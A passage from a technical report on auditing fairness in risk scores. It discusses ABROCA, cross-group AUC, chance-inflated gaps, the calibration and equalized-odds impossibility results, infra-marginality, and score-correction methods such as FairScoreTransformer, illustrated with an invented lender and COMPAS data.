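The last row of the table is a measure that education researchers use widely under the name ABROCA, for absolute between-ROC area. Write ROC_a(p) for group a's true positive rate at the threshold where its false positive rate is p. ABROCA is then

∫₀¹ |ROC_a(p) − ROC_b(p)| dp.

ABROCA improves on comparing the areas under the two curves, because curves that cross can have equal areas under them. But it compares the groups at the same false positive rate, which may require a different threshold for each group. In the earlier example where one group gets a bonus and the other a penalty, ABROCA is zero, even though the true positive rates at a shared threshold of 0 are 0.98 and 0.50. ABROCA also did not reflect the improvement from leaving sex out of the census model.

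*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) audits four neural networks that predict whether a pupil will answer the next question correctly, using 15.9 million answers to mathematics questions. ABROCA between pupils who qualified for free school meals or similar support and those who did not was 0.018 to 0.023. At a shared threshold of 0.5, the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates was about 0.09 for every network. The most accurate network had the largest ABROCA but, by a small margin, the smallest gap at that threshold.

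Dang and colleagues prefer ABROCA because it distinguishes between the networks, while the decision gaps are nearly identical. That is a good reason to use it for finding which network predicts less accurately for poorer pupils. But if a threshold of 0.5 determined who moves on to the next topic, the relevant figure would be the decision gap of 0.09.

Cross-group measures address the problem of shifted scores. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, define the cross-group AUC, or xAUC, as the probability that a random person with a positive outcome from one group scores higher than a random person with a negative outcome from the other:

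xAUC(a, b) = P(R_a1 > R_b0),

where R_a1 is the score of the person from group a with outcome 1 and R_b0 that of the person from group b with outcome 0. In the bonus example, the area under the ROC curve is 0.92 within both groups. Across groups, a person with a positive outcome from the favoured group outranks one with a negative outcome from the other group 99.8% of the time. The reverse comparison is a coin toss, at 50%.

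Kallus and Zhou also trained a recidivism model on the COMPAS data, with higher scores for people judged less likely to reoffend. Within groups, it ranked black defendants slightly more accurately than white defendants, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.737 and 0.701. Yet black defendants who did not reoffend outranked white reoffenders only 60% of the time, while white defendants who did not reoffend outranked black reoffenders 81% of the time. The disparity was greater among people who reoffended. Defendants of either race who did not reoffend outranked black reoffenders 77% of the time but white reoffenders only 64%, so the model tended to score white reoffenders higher than black reoffenders.

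Separation makes ABROCA zero and the two cross-group AUCs equal, but a model can meet both conditions without satisfying separation. Suppose the repayers have the scores of the main example and every defaulter in both groups scores 0.1. Every repayer then outranks every defaulter, so every AUC is 1, within and across groups, and ABROCA is zero. A lender with a threshold of 0.5 still refuses half of group b's repayers and none of group a's.

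This happens because spacing false positive rates evenly amounts to drawing thresholds from the scores of defaulters. No defaulter scores above 0.1, so the thresholds that divide the repayers are never used. The rank-based gap draws thresholds from everyone's scores, so it includes them. Becker and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation in which the two groups' positive classes moved increasingly far apart. The ROC measures did not reflect the growing difference, because both positive classes had also become well separated from the negative ones.

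### Gaps that arise by chance

Sampling error biases absolute gaps upward. When two groups do not really differ, it makes the mean gap positive in some samples and negative in others, but it can only increase an absolute gap. Suppose a lender has 100 repayers in one group and 40 in the other, all with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a typical audit, chance alone would produce an average absolute gap of about 0.06 and a largest gap of about 0.16.

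Researchers have studied this effect most closely for ABROCA. In *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers and Baker (2024) simulated two groups of equal size with the same true ROC curve, which had an area of 0.8 under it. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 cases, 95% of the values were above roughly 0.03, so an auditor who treated the usual interval's exclusion of zero as proof of a disparity would find one where none existed. The inflation was worse when one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data.

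A randomization test deals with this by shuffling the group labels many times and counting how often the shuffled data produce a disparity as large as the real one. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, recommends it for ABROCA because none of the standard distributions he tried fits. The test limits false alarms but can still miss real disparities. With 1,000 test cases in two equal groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true areas under the curves differed by at least 0.1. A difference of 0.05 required well over 2,000 cases. When 90% of the cases came from one group, even 2,000 were too few to detect a difference of 0.1 reliably.

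Dang and colleagues' audit shows how much the interpretation of an ABROCA depends on the value expected by chance. Over all pupils, the ABROCA was 0.018, larger than any value from 200 shuffles of the labels. But when they split the data into 195 mathematical topics, shuffled labels also gave a median of 0.018. With the real labels, the median across topics was 0.029 and the highest value was 0.122. They count 39 topics as significant, but call this an upper limit because their test for single topics didn't account for answers from the same pupil being related.

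Bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling the data, are less reliable in small groups. According to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), resamples of a small group with a rare outcome often contain no cases of some kind, and the intervals tend to be off-centre and too narrow. Each summary in this section should therefore be reported with the value that shuffled labels produce, especially for the minority groups that audits are meant to protect.

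### Thresholds that nobody would use

A company that can afford to make a special offer to 5% of its customers will never set its threshold at a score that half of them exceed. De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-centric fairness*, object that measures over the whole scale penalize gaps at thresholds like that one, where no decision will ever be made. They propose to count only thresholds from some minimum τ upwards. They work with demographic parity, but the same restriction among people with outcome y gives

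∫_τ^1 |G_y(t)| dt.

This is still a Wasserstein-1 distance between score distributions, but after raising every score below τ to τ. This removes differences among people who have no chance of the positive decision.

Restricting the range of thresholds can increase the measured disparity as well as reduce it. If the invented lender only considers thresholds from 0.5 to just below 0.9, the average gap is 0.495 among repayers and 0.07 among defaulters, compared with 0.326 and 0.10 over the whole scale. These averages are divided by the width of the range. De Vos and colleagues' formula omits that step, so it tends to give a smaller number for a narrower range. This probably explains part of their finding that models look fairer at higher values of τ.

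De Vos and colleagues trained models on three datasets with a penalty on group differences, either over all scores or only among top scorers. The narrower penalty gave a better balance of accuracy and parity, and its advantage grew with τ and with the amount of bias in the data. When the data had little bias, the two performed about equally. The comparison somewhat favours the narrower penalty, since they judged both on the range it targets. The narrower penalty still makes sense, because forcing scores to match where they have no effect lowers accuracy with no benefit.

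The usual reply is that thresholds change after deployment, as Medina-Olivares and colleagues argue for lending. *AdapFair* (2024) adds that a threshold that gives parity on one dataset may not do so on another. De Vos and colleagues accept that budgets and costs move the threshold, so they propose a range of thresholds instead of a single one. The main disagreement is about whether anyone can know that range in advance.

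A company running its own campaign can probably say which thresholds will be used. A credit bureau or the developer of a bail score usually can't, because other organizations set the thresholds, and some may also use the score to set prices or supervision levels. Measuring disparity across the whole scale is the safer default for such scores. If a narrower range is justified, the auditor should choose it before looking at the gaps. Otherwise, the invented lender could include only thresholds of 0.5 and above and report a gap of 0.07 among defaulters, even though the gap is 0.18 at its actual threshold of 0.4.

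## Calibration conflicts with equal average scores but not always with equal error rates

When base rates differ between groups, a score that is calibrated within each group cannot satisfy GEO unless it predicts every outcome perfectly. An auditor who compares the groups' average scores for each outcome will therefore find a gap for at least one of them, however carefully the developer built the model. Thresholded equalized odds is easier to reconcile with calibration, because a calibrated score can sometimes produce equal error rates at a particular threshold.

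### Two lines that meet at perfect prediction

Calibration fixes the total of a group's scores. In group 1 of the invented lender's table, 100 of the 200 applicants repay, and the group's scores add up to 100 because the share who repay at each score equals that score. If every repayer scored 1, every defaulter would have to score 0. The repayers average 0.756, so their scores add up to 75.6, and the remaining 24.4 belongs to the 100 defaulters, who average 0.244. In group 2, the scores add up to 40 because 40 applicants repay. Those repayers average 0.43, for a total of 17.2, which leaves 22.8 for the 160 defaulters, an average of 0.1425.

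Write m for a group's base rate. The repayers' average shortfall is the generalized false negative rate, c_fn, and the defaulters' average score is the generalized false positive rate, c_fp. The two totals are equal, so

m · c_fn = (1 − m) · c_fp, or c_fn = ((1 − m)/m) · c_fp.

Pleiss and colleagues show this graphically, with c_fp on the horizontal axis and c_fn on the vertical axis. Every calibrated score for a group lies on a straight line through the origin with slope (1 − m)/m. The slope is 1 for group 1 (base rate 0.5) and 4 for group 2 (base rate 0.2). GEO requires both groups to be at the same point. Lines with different slopes meet only at the origin, where every defaulter scores 0 and every repayer scores 1. This proves the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues that calibration within groups and both balance conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction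 is perfect.

The score that gives everyone the group's base rate is at the other end of each line, at (0.5, 0.5) for group 1 and (0.2, 0.8) for group 2. No calibrated score has higher generalized error rates than this constant score. The lender's scores are about 51% of the way from the constant score to perfect prediction in group 1, but only 29% in group 2.

The proof holds however the scores are computed, so it applies to both human judgement and algorithms, whether or not they use group membership. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect test that estimates a person's chance of being a carrier must have skewed estimates for at least one sex, give non-carriers of one sex a higher average estimate than those of the other, or do the same for carriers.

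Relaxing calibration slightly does not remove the conflict. Suppose GEO holds, with an average score of y for people with outcome 1 and x for people with outcome 0 in both groups. The average score in group a is then m_a y + (1 − m_a)x. Subtracting the base rate from the average score in each group and comparing the results gives

(E[R | A = b] − m_b) − (E[R | A = a] − m_a) = (m_a − m_b)(1 − (y − x)).

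If the base rates are unequal, the right side is zero only if y is 1 and x is 0. A score that is too high by the same amount in both groups therefore cannot satisfy GEO either. Smola and Smola credit this result to Stewart and colleagues.

The formula also shows how much calibration a lender gives up. In the model that satisfied separation earlier, repayers averaged 0.70 and defaulters 0.30, so the right side is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Group 1's average score equals its base rate of 0.50, but group 2's average score is 0.38 and its base rate is 0.20. Among applicants with a score of 0.9, 86% repay in group 1 and 60% in group 2. A loan officer who knew this would have a reason to interpret the same score differently for each group. Kleinberg and colleagues value calibration because it removes that incentive.

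With equal base rates the two lines coincide, but the groups may still be at different points on the line. This happens with Hedden's coins, where the two rooms have generalized false negative rates of 0.18 and 0.48. Giving a random 94% of the coins in the more predictable room a score of 0.5 would satisfy GEO and keep the scores calibrated. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that without random choices, when everyone with the same features must get the same score, deciding whether any informative solution exists is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known.

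### Nearly equal averages

Even if an auditor allows a small difference in error rates between the groups, the scores must still be very accurate. Suppose calibration is exact and each generalized error rate may differ between the groups by up to 0.05. Group 1 is at some point (x, x) on its line and group 2 is at (z, 4z). Both z and 4z must be within 0.05 of x, so they differ by at most 0.10 and z is at most 0.033. Repayers' scores must then average at least 0.92 in group 1 and 0.87 in group 2. The lender's repayers average 0.756 and 0.43.

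Kleinberg and colleagues prove a general version in which calibration may also be slightly off. If all three conditions hold to within a factor of 1 ± ε, then either the base rates differ by no more than f(ε) or people with outcome 1 average at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

f(ε) = √ε · max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

For ε = 0.01, f(ε) is 0.105, so a lender with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2 would need repayers' scores to average at least 0.895. For ε = 0.05, f(ε) is about 0.32, which exceeds the difference in base rates, so the theorem doesn't restrict this lender's scores. The theorem shows that the conflict fades gradually, but it is too loose for an auditor to work out what a 5% tolerance permits.

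Smola and Smola's approximate result applies when auditors test weighted combinations of threshold gaps. A calibrated score that passes the k most informative of these tests is on average at most 1/(√(k + 1) · |m_a − m_b|) from the outcome in each group. With 100 tests and base rates 0.3 apart, the limit is 0.33. The invented lender's scores are within this limit, at 0.244 and 0.228, even though they are far from satisfying separation.

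### Equalizing one cost by withholding information

GEO imposes two equations. Pleiss and colleagues asked what happens if a developer keeps calibration and requires only one, and they defined the cost of a score for group t as

g_t = a_t · c_fp + b_t · c_fn,

where the weights a_t and b_t are not negative and at least one is positive. Setting b_t to zero compares only generalized false positive rates, and setting a_t to zero compares only generalized false negative rates. Calibrated scores can have equal costs in this sense. If they also have equal costs under a second, genuinely different pair of weights, both groups must be at the origin again.

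To equalize the costs, the developer makes the scores worse for the group with the lower cost. A random share α of that group gets the group's base rate as a score, and everyone else's score stays as it was. The group's point then moves along its line towards the constant score. If group 2 has the lower cost, the required share is

α = (g_1 − g_2) / (g_2* − g_2),

where g_2* is the cost of giving everyone in group 2 the base rate.

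The invented lender cannot equalize either error rate alone this way. Its generalized false negative rates are 0.244 in group 1 and 0.57 in group 2, and a constant score would raise group 1's rate only to 0.5. Its generalized false positive rates are 0.244 and 0.1425, and a constant score would raise group 2's rate only to 0.2. The lender can equalize the sum of the two rates, because a constant score always has a sum of 1. The sums are 0.488 in group 1 and 0.7125 in group 2, so α is about 0.44, and the lender would replace the scores of 44% of group 1 with 0.5. That reduces the mean gap among repayers from 0.33 to 0.21, but it raises the gap among defaulters from 0.10 to 0.21 and does not help anyone in group 2.

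Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated alternative to this random choice has lower generalized error rates, provided that the developer cannot improve the original scores. Cost increases steadily along each line, so only one point on each line has the required cost. A different method might spread the harm more evenly within the group but could not reduce the total.

Their experiments, published in 2017, gave a different outcome on each of three datasets. With the income data, the developers of a hypothetical recruiting tool wanted equal generalized false negative rates for men and women, so that the tool would not underestimate one sex's salaries. Withholding information achieved this but widened the difference in generalized false positive rates. The health data covered 906 adults, and the cost function weighted a missed heart condition three times as heavily as a false alarm. Middle-aged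 and older adults already had nearly equal costs, so little had to change.

The third dataset contained COMPAS scores, and the aim was to give black and white defendants who did not reoffend the same average risk score. This was impossible because black defendants who did not reoffend had a higher average score than the white group's overall rate of reoffending. Even giving every white defendant that rate as a score would not have closed the gap. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that developers should often choose between calibration and equal error rates, and that better data on the group with the higher error rate would help more than any correction.

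### Equal error rates at one threshold

The conflict with calibration applies to generalized error rates. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) require the score to be calibrated but require equal error rates only for the decisions made from it. Calibration constrains a group's average scores, while each decision depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls, so a developer may be able to satisfy both requirements.

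The possibility depends on predictive values, the shares of decisions that turn out to be right. Suppose a lender has already settled on a set of decisions. A calibrated score can produce exactly these decisions at a shared threshold t if and only if, in every group,

P(Y = 1 | yes) > t and P(Y = 0 | no) ≥ 1 − t.

The condition is necessary because, under calibration, the repayment rate of the people approved equals their average score, and so does that of the people refused. Everyone approved scores above t, so their repayment rate is above t. Everyone refused scores at most t, so their repayment rate is at most t. The condition is also sufficient, because each person's score can be set to the repayment rate among people in their group who received the same decision. This score is calibrated by construction and has two values per group, which the threshold separates. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar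 also approve people exactly at the threshold, which swaps the strict and weak inequalities.

The invented lender can do this at a threshold of 0.5. It starts from the partly random approvals described earlier, under which 36% of repayers and 4% of defaulters in each group get loans.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment rate of approved applicants, used as their new score | 0.90 | 0.69 |
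| Repayment rate of refused applicants, used as their new score | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| True positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| False positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Average new score of repayers | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Average new score of defaulters | 0.42 | 0.16 |

The new scores are calibrated within groups and satisfy thresholded equalized odds, but they do not satisfy GEO. The groups' points still lie on their separate lines, as the theorem requires.

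At the threshold of 0.82 from the lending example, the only solution is to refuse everybody. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an approved applicant repays are

P(Y = 1 | yes) / P(Y = 0 | yes) = (m / (1 − m)) · (true positive rate / false positive rate).

No one in group 1 has a score above 0.9, so the group's true positive rate can be at most nine times its false positive rate. If group 2 has the same error rates, its approved applicants have repayment odds of at most 9/4, a repayment rate of 69%, so a calibrated score cannot put them all above 0.82. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar emphasize that more informative data would ease this limit, because a more accurate score can reach a higher ratio of true to false positives.

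A score with only two values per group discards much of what the lender knows, so the paper's method constructs a better one. It first finds the feasible pair of error rates with the lowest loss for the lender. It then changes the original scores as little as possible, in mean squared terms, while preserving calibration and producing those error rates. This step is a linear program whose unknowns are the probabilities of moving someone from each old score to each new one.

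Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to COMPAS, using records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Of these, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. They coded not reoffending as 1, as this report does, and used a threshold of 0.54, which matched ProPublica's line between low and high risk. The method eliminated the racial differences in both error rates and kept the scores calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues' negative result for the same tool still holds, because Pleiss and colleagues required equal average scores, while Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar required only equal shares of scores above 0.54.

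In the lending application, the method had to equalize only the true positive rates. It used a national survey to predict whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills in every month of 2016, and compared people with at most a secondary education to people with more education. The lender treated a default as ten times as costly as a missed good borrower, so the threshold was about 0.91.

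| Score | True positive rates, more / less educated | False positive rates, more / less educated | Lender's loss | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.795 / 0.661 | 0.341 / 0.255 | 0.517 | 0.072 |
| Calibrated, with equal true positive rates | 0.727 / 0.727 | 0.299 / 0.339 | 0.532 | 0.073 |
| Most accurate without sensitive data | 0.603 / 0.518 | 0.202 / 0.230 | 0.591 | 0.077 |

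Equalizing true positive rates raised the lender's loss by about 3%. Requiring calibration as well did not raise it further, because the lowest loss possible with equal true positive rates was 0.532 even without calibration. Leaving out sensitive data, a common precaution, was worse for the lender and for creditworthy people in both groups. But the corrected decisions do not satisfy equalized odds, because among people who missed payments, the less educated were now more likely to get loans than the more educated. Before the correction, they had been less likely.

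### The price of the possibility result

The corrected scores are partly random. In the invented example, a random draw lowered the scores of 40 applicants in group 1 from 0.9 to 0.40. An applicant rejected because of the draw who asked what to improve would get no useful answer. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar's accuracy objective limits such changes but does not eliminate them.

Equal error rates also hold only at the chosen threshold, or within a band around it. The two-valued scores above work for any threshold from 0.40 to just below 0.69, but the band is this wide because the scores are uninformative. In group 1, the generalized false negative rate rises from 0.244 to 0.42, close to the 0.5 of a constant score. The lender could do better by keeping 0.9 for the approved applicants and 0.1 for 40 of the refused ones, and giving everyone else in group 1 a score of 0.5. This score is also calibrated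 and lowers the rate to 0.372, but thresholds from 0.40 to just below 0.50 no longer work. In Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar's general version of this choice, a developer who does not know the exact threshold can forbid scores inside an interval around it, which increases the error and shrinks the set of feasible decisions.

Equal error rates also produce unequal predictive values when base rates differ. By the formula for the odds, the repayment rate among approved applicants is higher in the group with the higher base rate, here 90% against 69%. In a worked example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the base rates for a bad outcome are 50% and 30%. Separate thresholds equalize the error rates, but in the second group the share of people labelled high-risk who have the bad outcome drops from 68.5% to 53.9%, and overall accuracy drops from 75.1% to 72.9%. A judge who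 saw only the label would be right to trust it less for that group, even if the underlying scores were perfectly calibrated.

In recent work, Benger and Ligett start from calibrated scores and look for the best decisions with equal predictive values, leaving error rates unequal. They prove that if the scores are slightly miscalibrated, the predictive values differ between groups by at most twice the largest calibration error. For example, if scores are off by up to 0.02, the difference is at most 0.04. In their experiments, the difference was considerably smaller than the proven limit.

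*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. People in its model respond to the decision rule, and a designer can choose a rule that equalizes both error rates and predictive values across groups, even if the groups face quite different costs. By the formula for the odds, an imperfect rule can do this only by making the groups' base rates equal. That might be realistic for an outcome people can control, such as completing a training course, but it is less plausible for loan repayment after a recession. Knowing that a suitable rule exists also doesn't let a lender predict how people will respond.

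### Infra-marginality

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that equal error rates are usually not worth having, contrary to the assumption behind all these methods. They propose estimating each person's chance of a positive outcome as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to everybody. A person just above the threshold then has the same chance of a positive outcome in every group, so everyone faces the same standard. Error rates also depend on people far from the threshold, so these rates differ between groups whenever the distributions of chances differ. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

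With a threshold of 0.4, the invented lender has a true positive rate of 0.92 for group 1 and 0.60 for group 2. The rates differ because 40% of the repayers in group 2 have a score of 0.1, compared with 8% in group 1. The lender refuses every applicant with that score, regardless of group. On Corbett-Davies and Goel's view, the gap reflects a difference between the groups' applicants and is not evidence that the rule is unfair.

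Corbett-Davies and Goel use defendants in Broward County to illustrate the downside of closing such gaps. About 79% of black defendants and 88% of white defendants avoided rearrest for a violent offence. Suppose a court releases everyone with a better than 75% chance of avoiding it. To release equal shares of the black and white defendants who would avoid rearrest, the court would have to raise the threshold to 83% for white defendants and lower it to 69% for black defendants. (The paper assigns these thresholds to the opposite groups, which would widen the gap and contradicts its conclusion that white defendants would face the stricter standard.) The court would then detain a white defendant with an 80% chance of avoiding rearrest and release a black defendant with a 70% chance. They add that violent crime mostly harms people who know the offender, so black communities would suffer much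 of the harm from the lower threshold.

Hardt and colleagues defended equalized odds partly as an incentive to collect better data on the group with more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that the gap in error rates in Broward County did not come from worse data. The area under the ROC curve was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. A developer could also close the gap by making the predictions worse. If one repeatedly pools low-risk and high-risk black defendants and gives them the pool's average, their scores gather around 79%, above the release threshold, and the court releases more of them. The gap closed when the area under the curve had fallen to 0.57, hardly better than guessing. This method would not help in an audit of average scores, because withholding information from a calibrated group's predictions raises both of its generalized error rates, and the gap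 in average scores among people who avoid rearrest would grow.

In other respects GEO is more exposed to the objection than thresholded equalized odds. For a calibrated score,

c_fp = (m − E[R²]) / (1 − m),

where the average is over the whole group. Together with the line through the origin, this means that the base rate and the average squared score determine both generalized error rates. No threshold appears in the formula. A mean gap in a calibrated score therefore shows that the groups differ in base rate or in predictability, and it cannot show that anyone applied a stricter standard to one of them.

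A group's error rate can fall even when the group becomes worse off. Suppose a court detains 20 of 100 defendants who would not have reoffended. The police then start arresting people from the same group for minor drug offences, and the court releases 100 such people who also would not have reoffended. The share wrongly detained falls from 20% to 10%, but the original 20 are still detained and 100 more people have been arrested. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe this case without the numbers.

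The case for a single threshold depends on the score being the best available estimate, and Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves explain how a calibrated score can fall short of that. A bank that wants to avoid minority applicants could score people by neighbourhood alone. If half of a neighbourhood's applicants have a 95% chance of repaying and half have a 55% chance, everyone there gets a calibrated score of 0.75, and a threshold of 0.82 excludes them all, including the people at 95%. The score would pass a calibration check, but a true positive rate of zero would at least prompt questions. Corbett-Davies and Goel would use the applicants' individual records rather than equalize error rates, and that seems right. But an outside auditor often cannot tell whether a developer has ignored useful data, and a gap in error rates may be the only visible sign.

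The recorded outcome or the score may also be biased against one group. Because arrest records partly reflect policing, Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend predicting outcomes less affected by policing, such as arrests for violence. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) analyses a lender that systematically underestimates one group's scores and so approves too few people from that group. A fairness constraint that raises the approval rate can then leave the group better off. But the benefit depends on the direction and size of the error, and equal error rates will correct it exactly only by chance.

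*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) supports the objection with simulations in which group fairness constraints increased a measure of infra-marginality, by about 19% in one case. This support is weaker than it appears because the measure stayed close to the classifier's error rate in most of the simulations, so the increase may largely reflect the known loss of accuracy from such constraints.

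A deeper disagreement is about what people are owed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that in detention decisions, the error that matters to due process is holding someone who would not have offended, so the rate of that error should be equal across groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow that detaining a black defendant might have a higher social cost than detaining a white one, which would justify different thresholds. But their framework would set those thresholds by estimating the costs, which would not necessarily equalize error rates. Someone who regards equal protection from wrongful detention as a right will not accept total costs as a justification for unequal error rates.

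## Models corrected to meet one criterion and tested on the other

A developer who finds a disparity can correct the scores, correct the decisions, or retrain the model to bring the groups' score distributions closer together. Each fix also changes the results of audits it does not target, and not always for the better.

### Correcting scores with FairScoreTransformer

Wei and colleagues enforce GEO with a method called FairScoreTransformer. It takes an existing score r and returns a corrected score r′ that stays as close to r as the fairness constraint allows. The measure of closeness is cross-entropy,

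E[ −r log r′ − (1 − r) log(1 − r′) ],

which is lowest when r′ equals r and grows quickly when r′ is confidently wrong. The corrected scores must also satisfy GEO within the tolerance ε defined earlier.

Each constraint gets a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price for breaking it. For any one person, the prices combine into a single number μ, and setting the derivative to zero gives

r/r′ − (1 − r)/(1 − r′) = μ.

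This rearranges to the quadratic μr′² − (1 + μ)r′ + r = 0, which has one solution between 0 and 1:

r′ = ( 1 + μ − √((1 + μ)² − 4rμ) ) / (2μ).

The score stays the same if μ is 0, falls if μ is positive, and rises if μ is negative. A small μ changes the score by about −μr(1 − r), so scores near the middle of the scale change more than scores near the ends.

For someone in group a with features x,

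μ = Σ_y [ P(Y = y | x) / P(Y = y) ] · [ λ_{a,y} / P(A = a | Y = y) − Σ_b λ_{b,y} ],

where P(Y = 1 | x) is the original score r. There is one multiplier λ for each combination of group and outcome. With two groups, the developer has only four numbers to find, however many people or features the data contain. They come from the dual problem, which is to minimize

E[ g(μ; r) ] + ε Σ |λ|,

where g is the negative of the cross-entropy for one person, minus μr′. The problem is convex, so standard algorithms can solve it. A larger tolerance ε makes the multipliers more expensive, which keeps them near zero and leaves the scores closer to the originals.

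Where the law forbids a decision maker to use group membership, a second classifier estimates the probability that a person belongs to each group, and these estimates replace a in the formula. The method can also produce training data instead of scores. It enters each person twice, once with outcome 1 and weight r′ and once with outcome 0 and weight 1 − r′, and anyone can then train an ordinary classifier on the weighted data.

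If the user wants decisions, the last step is to pick the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on the training data, without considering the groups.

### The invented lender's corrected scores

Applying the method to the invented lender with a tolerance of zero gives these scores:

| Original score | Corrected score, group 1 | Corrected score, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
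| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Repayers now have an average score of 0.56 in both groups and defaulters 0.19, so GEO holds. The average cross-entropy rises from 0.39 to 0.44. An applicant from group 2 with a 50% chance of repaying now scores higher than an applicant from group 1 with a 90% chance.

The effect on decisions depends on the threshold.

| Threshold on corrected scores | True positive rate, group 1 | True positive rate, group 2 | False positive rate, group 1 | False positive rate, group 2 |
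|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 |

At the lender's threshold of 0.4, the correction narrows the gap in true positive rates from 0.32 to 0.12 and the gap in false positive rates from 0.18 to 0.02. At 0.2, the corrected scores lead to the same decisions as the original ones, so the gaps are still 0.32 and 0.18. At 0.7, the true positive rate is 0.495 higher for group 1 with the original scores, but 0.60 higher for group 2 with the corrected scores.

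Choosing the threshold for accuracy does not determine a single value. Any threshold from 0.13 to just below 0.66 makes 83% of the decisions correct, so the last step of the method gives no basis for choosing 0.4 over 0.2.

In the longer version of their paper, Wei and colleagues derive a formula that explains these results. The corrected score exceeds a threshold c exactly when

r − c(1 − c)μ > c.

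Because μ differs between the groups, using one threshold on the corrected scores is equivalent to using a separate threshold for each group on the original scores. For the hypothetical lender, a threshold of 0.4 on the corrected scores corresponds to original-score thresholds of 0.55 in group 1 and 0.24 in group 2.

Separate thresholds are also the usual way to equalize decisions directly. Wei and colleagues compare their formula with Menon and Williamson's earlier work on the most accurate rules for equal opportunity. When the group is known, both approaches multiply each group's scores by a constant and then apply one threshold. As this similarity suggests, scores corrected for GEO often lead to fairly equal decisions. But FairScoreTransformer chooses its constants to equalize averages, in which gaps at different thresholds can cancel out.

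### FairScoreTransformer against ten other methods

Wei and colleagues tested the method on the Adult census data (45,222 people), COMPAS (6,167), German credit (1,000) and a survey of medical spending (15,830). They randomly split each dataset ten times, using 75% for training and 25% for testing. The base classifiers were logistic regression and gradient boosting. They compared the method with ten others, including some that alter the training data, some that constrain training and some that adjust the output.

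The experiments evaluated each method in two ways where possible. One set of plots compared the GEO gap with the quality of the scores, measured by the area under the ROC curve and the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities). The other set compared the equalized odds gap of the decisions with their accuracy.

On the scores, FairScoreTransformer did at least as well as the other methods, apart from a few slight exceptions with gradient boosting. Its main advantage was reaching smaller gaps, especially for GEO. On the decisions, it was usually close to the best method and sometimes the best, but it could not always reach gaps as small as the other methods did, most clearly on the Adult data. Wei and colleagues warn that applying a threshold can undermine the fairness of the corrected scores.

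FairScoreTransformer's strongest competitor was reductions, which retrains the base classifier about 30 times with different penalties for errors on different people, then picks one of the resulting classifiers at random for each decision. Reductions is designed to equalize decisions, and on the Adult data it achieved smaller gaps in decisions, while FairScoreTransformer achieved smaller gaps in scores. The same was true when neither method had access to the person's sex. On COMPAS without race, the results of all the methods were more alike.

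The score comparison may be somewhat unfair to reductions, because Wei and colleagues calculated the gap for each of that method's classifiers and then averaged the gaps. Suppose the method chooses with equal probability between two classifiers, one favouring men by 0.1 and the other favouring women by 0.1. The average gap is 0.1, but the gap in expected scores, which take both classifiers into account, is zero. Some of FairScoreTransformer's lead on GEO could therefore come from how the gap was calculated. The warning about thresholds is unaffected because it concerns FairScoreTransformer's own decisions.

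A further test combined sex and race into four groups: white men, black men, white women and black women. The gap was the largest difference between any two groups. The correction again reduced the gaps in average scores more than the gaps in decisions. For equalized odds, the results improved when the developers fitted the multipliers on the test data, which they could do because the fitting requires no outcomes. Four groups and two outcomes give eight averages to control, and a correction that fits the training data may fit new people less well.

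The version that produces training data was less reliable. With gradient boosting, it did worse on the Adult and medical data, probably because the new classifier only approximated the corrected scores. But with logistic regression on COMPAS, it was among the best methods for decisions.

Several competing methods had trouble running. One, which constrains error rates during training, failed on nine of ten COMPAS splits with the full set of features. It ran with fewer features, but on the Adult data it never reduced the decision gap between men and women below 0.2. The comparison among ten methods therefore partly reflects differences in software, and the weaker methods' results provide little evidence about the ideas behind them.

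### Correcting decisions with separate thresholds

Hardt and colleagues keep the scores but change the rule that turns them into decisions. By choosing randomly between thresholds, a lender can reach the points below a group's ROC curve (see the first section), so it can place all groups at any point that lies below all their curves. The lender picks the shared point with the lowest expected cost, which is always on the upper left edge of the region below all the curves.

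The lender then has to bring each group to the chosen point. If scores are spread continuously, two thresholds per group are enough. The lender refuses everyone below the lower one, approves everyone above the upper one, and approves people in between with a fixed probability. A group whose curve passes through the chosen point needs only one threshold and no random approvals.

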